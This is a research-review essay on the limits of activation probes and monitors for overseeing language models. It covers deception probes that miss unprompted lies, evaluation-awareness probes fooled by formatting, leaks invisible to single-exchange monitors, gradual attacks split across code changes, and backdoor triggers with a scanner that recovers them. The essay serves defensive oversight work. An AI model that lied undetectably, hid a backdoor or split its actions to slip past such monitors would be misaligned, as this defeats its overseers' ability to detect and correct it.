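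A lie detector can have a good overall score and still miss most of the lies that models tell unprompted. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a detector on a mix of instructed and unprompted lies, and reports an AUROC of 94% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 98% on a 70-billion-parameter one. The detector recognised the instructed lies almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the unprompted ones in the smaller model and 2% in the larger. The paper does not take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies were subtle. However, unprompted lies are the ones an operator mostly cares about.

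Such probes may be detecting the instruction a model received rather than a lie in its response. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), researchers gave the model an honest or a deceptive instruction, then inserted a response that stated no answer and so could not be a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists other things that earlier lie probes had detected instead of lying, including negation, how probable the text was, scenarios about deception, and writing style. In the stress tests of *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, deception probes often wrongly flagged sarcasm and actors' lines that the model only had to repeat or translate.

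In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude that operators should stop looking for a universal deception probe. The best single probe they found improved AUROC by 3.2 percentage points. Using the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 10.8 points, but they chose those probes after seeing the results. Operators would instead have to know in advance which type to expect.

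Some questions related to deception have answers that can be checked independently. For example, an operator can check the file system to see whether an agent deleted a test file. In their maze experiments, Dimofte and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the goal lay to the left or right of the agent, and took the labels from the grid's coordinates instead of the model's output. Hollinsworth and colleagues' labels for false statements don't depend on intent, but they still require an assumption about what the model believed. Operators who have a choice should start with questions about the model's actions before turning to its intent.

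### Taking away the giveaway

Even with sound labels, a probe may score well by detecting some other feature of the text that correlates with the label. Devbunova (2026) tested this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* for probes meant to show whether a model recognises an evaluation. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages. Benchmark questions also look different, with numbered options and fixed templates, so the probe might be learning only the layout.

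Devbunova had another model rewrite real users' requests as benchmark questions and matched the lengths of the original prompts. For the opposite case, an evaluation without the layout, the study used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. One probe on Llama 3.1 8B had the usual training, and another trained on all four kinds of prompt. These are the shares that each probe classified as evaluations:

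| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0% | 100% |
| Users' requests | 0% | 0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned the layout. Rewriting users' requests in a formal, academic tone without the template almost never fooled it. Some rewrites had accidentally included answers, and removing these made the probe more confident that the prompts were evaluations, raising the share from 55–70% to about 94%.

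The second probe looks much better, but its test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts, so it may have learned a different shortcut: recognising the collections. It classified none of the 920 prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as evaluations. An operator therefore can't rely on it to decide whether a safety test is trustworthy.

Not every operator can rewrite a dataset, but training a text classifier on the probe's labels takes minutes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns this into a rule. A probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats two baselines, which are always guessing the most common label and a classifier that reads only the prompt:

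$$\text{gain}=\text{probe accuracy}-\text{accuracy of the best baseline}$$

A probe that predicts with 93% accuracy whether a model's answers are correct may add little if 90% of them are, because guessing "correct" every time already scores 90%. If a classifier that counts words in the question scores 92%, the gain from using activations is one percentage point.

### Decodable but unused

A probe that passes these tests still shows only that the information is present. It doesn't show that the model uses it.

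An earlier worry was that the probe might be doing the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 categories as real parts of speech. "River" might always get label 17, for instance. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only memorise them. The gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the random one is its selectivity. These results are for ELMo, an early language model:

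| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. A smaller MLP was almost as accurate on the real task.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that simpler probes are better. In information theory, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation containing the answer, so they would always choose the most accurate probe. An operator's choice depends on the purpose. A monitor should use whichever probe works best on new data from other sources, while a claim that the model represents a property requires the control.

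The idea also works on current models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by recognising the position alone. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 28 percentage points of AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

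#### Tests that change the activations

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers remove it and see what changes. If a unit vector $u$ is the direction that carries the property, the simplest way is

$$h'=h-(u^\top h)\,u$$

Removing the component of $h=(3,4)$ along $u=(1,0)$ gives $(0,4)$. A linear probe along $u$ then outputs zero, and the component perpendicular to $u$ is unchanged.

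Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT's internal representations and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. How well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the prediction. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two necessary controls. Removing the same amount of random information must reduce performance less, and putting the property back must restore most of the performance. Without these controls, the drop may come from the disruption of the model rather than the loss of the property.

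Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced the computation behind a probe's score. They replaced parts of a small Gemma model with sparse features, which resemble those of a sparse autoencoder. They then worked backwards, once from the probe's score and once from the next token, to find the features that contributed to each. Finally, they removed features and recorded what happened:

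| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Those behind the probe's score only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those behind the next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the features the model used to detect the content were largely different from those it used to predict the next word. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes an insult, where the model safely continues with "removed". A toxicity probe will still give the quotation a high score, so an operator who blocks every high score would block the report along with the abuse. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, and in a small Llama model, removing the features behind the truthfulness score hardly changed that score. Both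 models had at most about two billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in large ones.

A signal that detects something perfectly may also be useless for repairing it. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied models with a deliberately harmless backdoor, in which a Latin-sounding phrase makes an English text continue in French. They trained two kinds of sparse autoencoder on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the best features of both recognised the phrase with an F1 score of 100%. With the first kind, switching off the selected features cut the rate of French answers by 79 percentage points, and activating a feature without the phrase produced French 89% of the time. With the second kind, the figures were 6 points and 2%. (The best values within each kind could come from different training runs.)

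The evidence an operator needs depends on what they want to do. An alarm for harmful requests needs only a reliable reading of the request, whether or not the model acts on it. An operator who wants to predict or edit the model's behaviour needs evidence from an intervention. Training a model against a probe can also make that probe unreliable.

### Facts outside the computation

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to transfer €500, and the service replies "accepted". An hour later the bank rejects the transfer. The agent's activations reflect "accepted" because that is what it read. Only the bank's records show that the payment failed. Similarly, activations can show that a user claims to be an administrator, but the operator needs login records to find out whether someone has stolen the administrator's password.

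Other facts concern several runs at once. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, examines leaks between customers of the same service. A customer asks for the delivery address on file and receives an address. From this one exchange, nobody can tell whether it belongs to the customer or to someone else. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of clean and leaking exchanges, then every monitor that sees one exchange obeys

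$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on leaks and the accuracy on clean exchanges. The total variation distance, TV, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If 40% of leaks show the wrong kind of value, such as a blood type instead of an address, and the rest look normal, the best possible balanced accuracy is 70%. A probe that works from the same tokens cannot exceed this limit, because its score is a function of those tokens.

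Xu tested nine language models as monitors. When leaks and clean answers looked alike, all nine inevitably performed at chance. When every leak showed the wrong kind of value, they averaged 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%. A monitor can therefore also fail to use information it has. In a separate test, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, and doing so takes fewer resources than capturing activations.

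A second run is needed to detect leaks that look normal. The operator changes the other customers' data, sends the same request again and checks whether the answer changes. Models scored 50.4% when they only imagined the second run, and 90.0% when given a real one and a rule for comparing the answers. Detection also depends on how much of the answer the operator compares. Checking only the requested field found 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Checking the whole answer found 90.4% of the leaks outside that field but also flagged 75.7% of clean answers, because models rarely word an answer the same way twice.

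*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) describes a similar limit for agents that send each other messages. Even someone who knew the exact probability of every message could not work out how much private information was leaking. That would require trusted records of the private information behind each message.

Harm can also be spread over many individually harmless requests. A user might ask for one part of an attack and, days later, use a different account to ask for another. Each run's activations cover only that run's tokens, so the operator has to link the requests to see the whole attack. In work by Hills and colleagues that Xu cites, attackers spread an attack over several code changes. Adding a monitor that followed suspicious links between changes cut the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%.

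### Dormant backdoors

A backdoor is in effect a conditional instruction, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. In symbols,

$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p_{\text{attack}}(y\mid x)&\text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger}\\ p_{\text{normal}}(y\mid x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An operator handling 100,000 requests a day could save every activation for a year and never see a backdoor become active if no user typed its trigger. Probes can recognise a backdoor once it is active, but *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods need prompts that set it off. Someone who has just downloaded the model doesn't have those prompts.

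The Microsoft team therefore examines the model before it serves anyone. Their scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the attack. It relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, with 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often recites some of its poisoned training examples.
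2. It looks for strings that recur in these texts.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and ranks them by three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to a trigger, the output has low entropy, and the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates really changes the model's answers.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered. The operator doesn't need the exact trigger, since part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true rate could still be around 20%.

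The scanner uses only attention scores and token probabilities, which a well-equipped traffic monitor can also record. It works because it chooses the model's inputs. It also detects only certain backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly tested fixed trigger phrases, in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and warn that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context or train the model to ignore phrases that nearly match the trigger.

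*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a harder case, a backdoor triggered by a tone of obsession with a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. This tested only the scanner's first step, with a single sampling setting, so the full scanner might do better. Still, a clean scan is much weaker evidence against a backdoor triggered by a topic or mood than against one triggered by a fixed phrase.

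### A stopping rule

These limits suggest a series of questions for an operator who is thinking of adding a deeper signal. If the answer to any of them is no, the operator should stop there and put the effort elsewhere.

1. Can the tokens and weights of this run settle the question? If not, the operator needs other records, a second run or a scan.
2. Is there a label that someone can check without relying on the signal itself? If not, the signal may suggest what to investigate but should not trigger automatic action.
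3. Does the signal beat the best text-based method that the operator can afford, on data without the obvious giveaways?
4. If the decision depends on what the model will do, does changing the activations change the behaviour, or does the signal at least predict it on new data?
5. Would the operator act differently often enough to cover the cost?

Reading activations is worthwhile for an operator who wants to stop harmful tool calls during long coding sessions. The request and the planned call are both in the tokens, and people can check the labels by reading the session against a written policy. On such sessions, the Iris Cyber Probe was clearly better than the text monitors at finding the harmful steps. A text monitor trained on the same labels might catch up, but it would have to run a language model on every step. The alarm concerns what the session contains, so the operator doesn't need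 to know whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads. A score that arrives before the tool call runs can prevent the damage, and computing it reduces throughput only slightly. For isolated questions to a chatbot, the text monitors did better than Iris, so the operator would have no reason to use the probe.

Suppose an operator of Gemma 3 12B wants to find sycophantic answers, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. These answers are in the token record, where people can label them. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that a simple text baseline, which weights words by how distinctive they are, reached an AUROC of 97% on factual questions and 91% on matters of opinion. Activation probes improved on it by only one to three percentage points. The operator can run the baseline on the finished answer before releasing it,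 without capture software or retraining probes after each update. A slightly better text classifier might well close the remaining gap, so the operator should use only the text. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same baseline scored 88% and 84%, and the probes gained three to eight points. An operator of that model should try a stronger text classifier first and use activations only if the gap remains.
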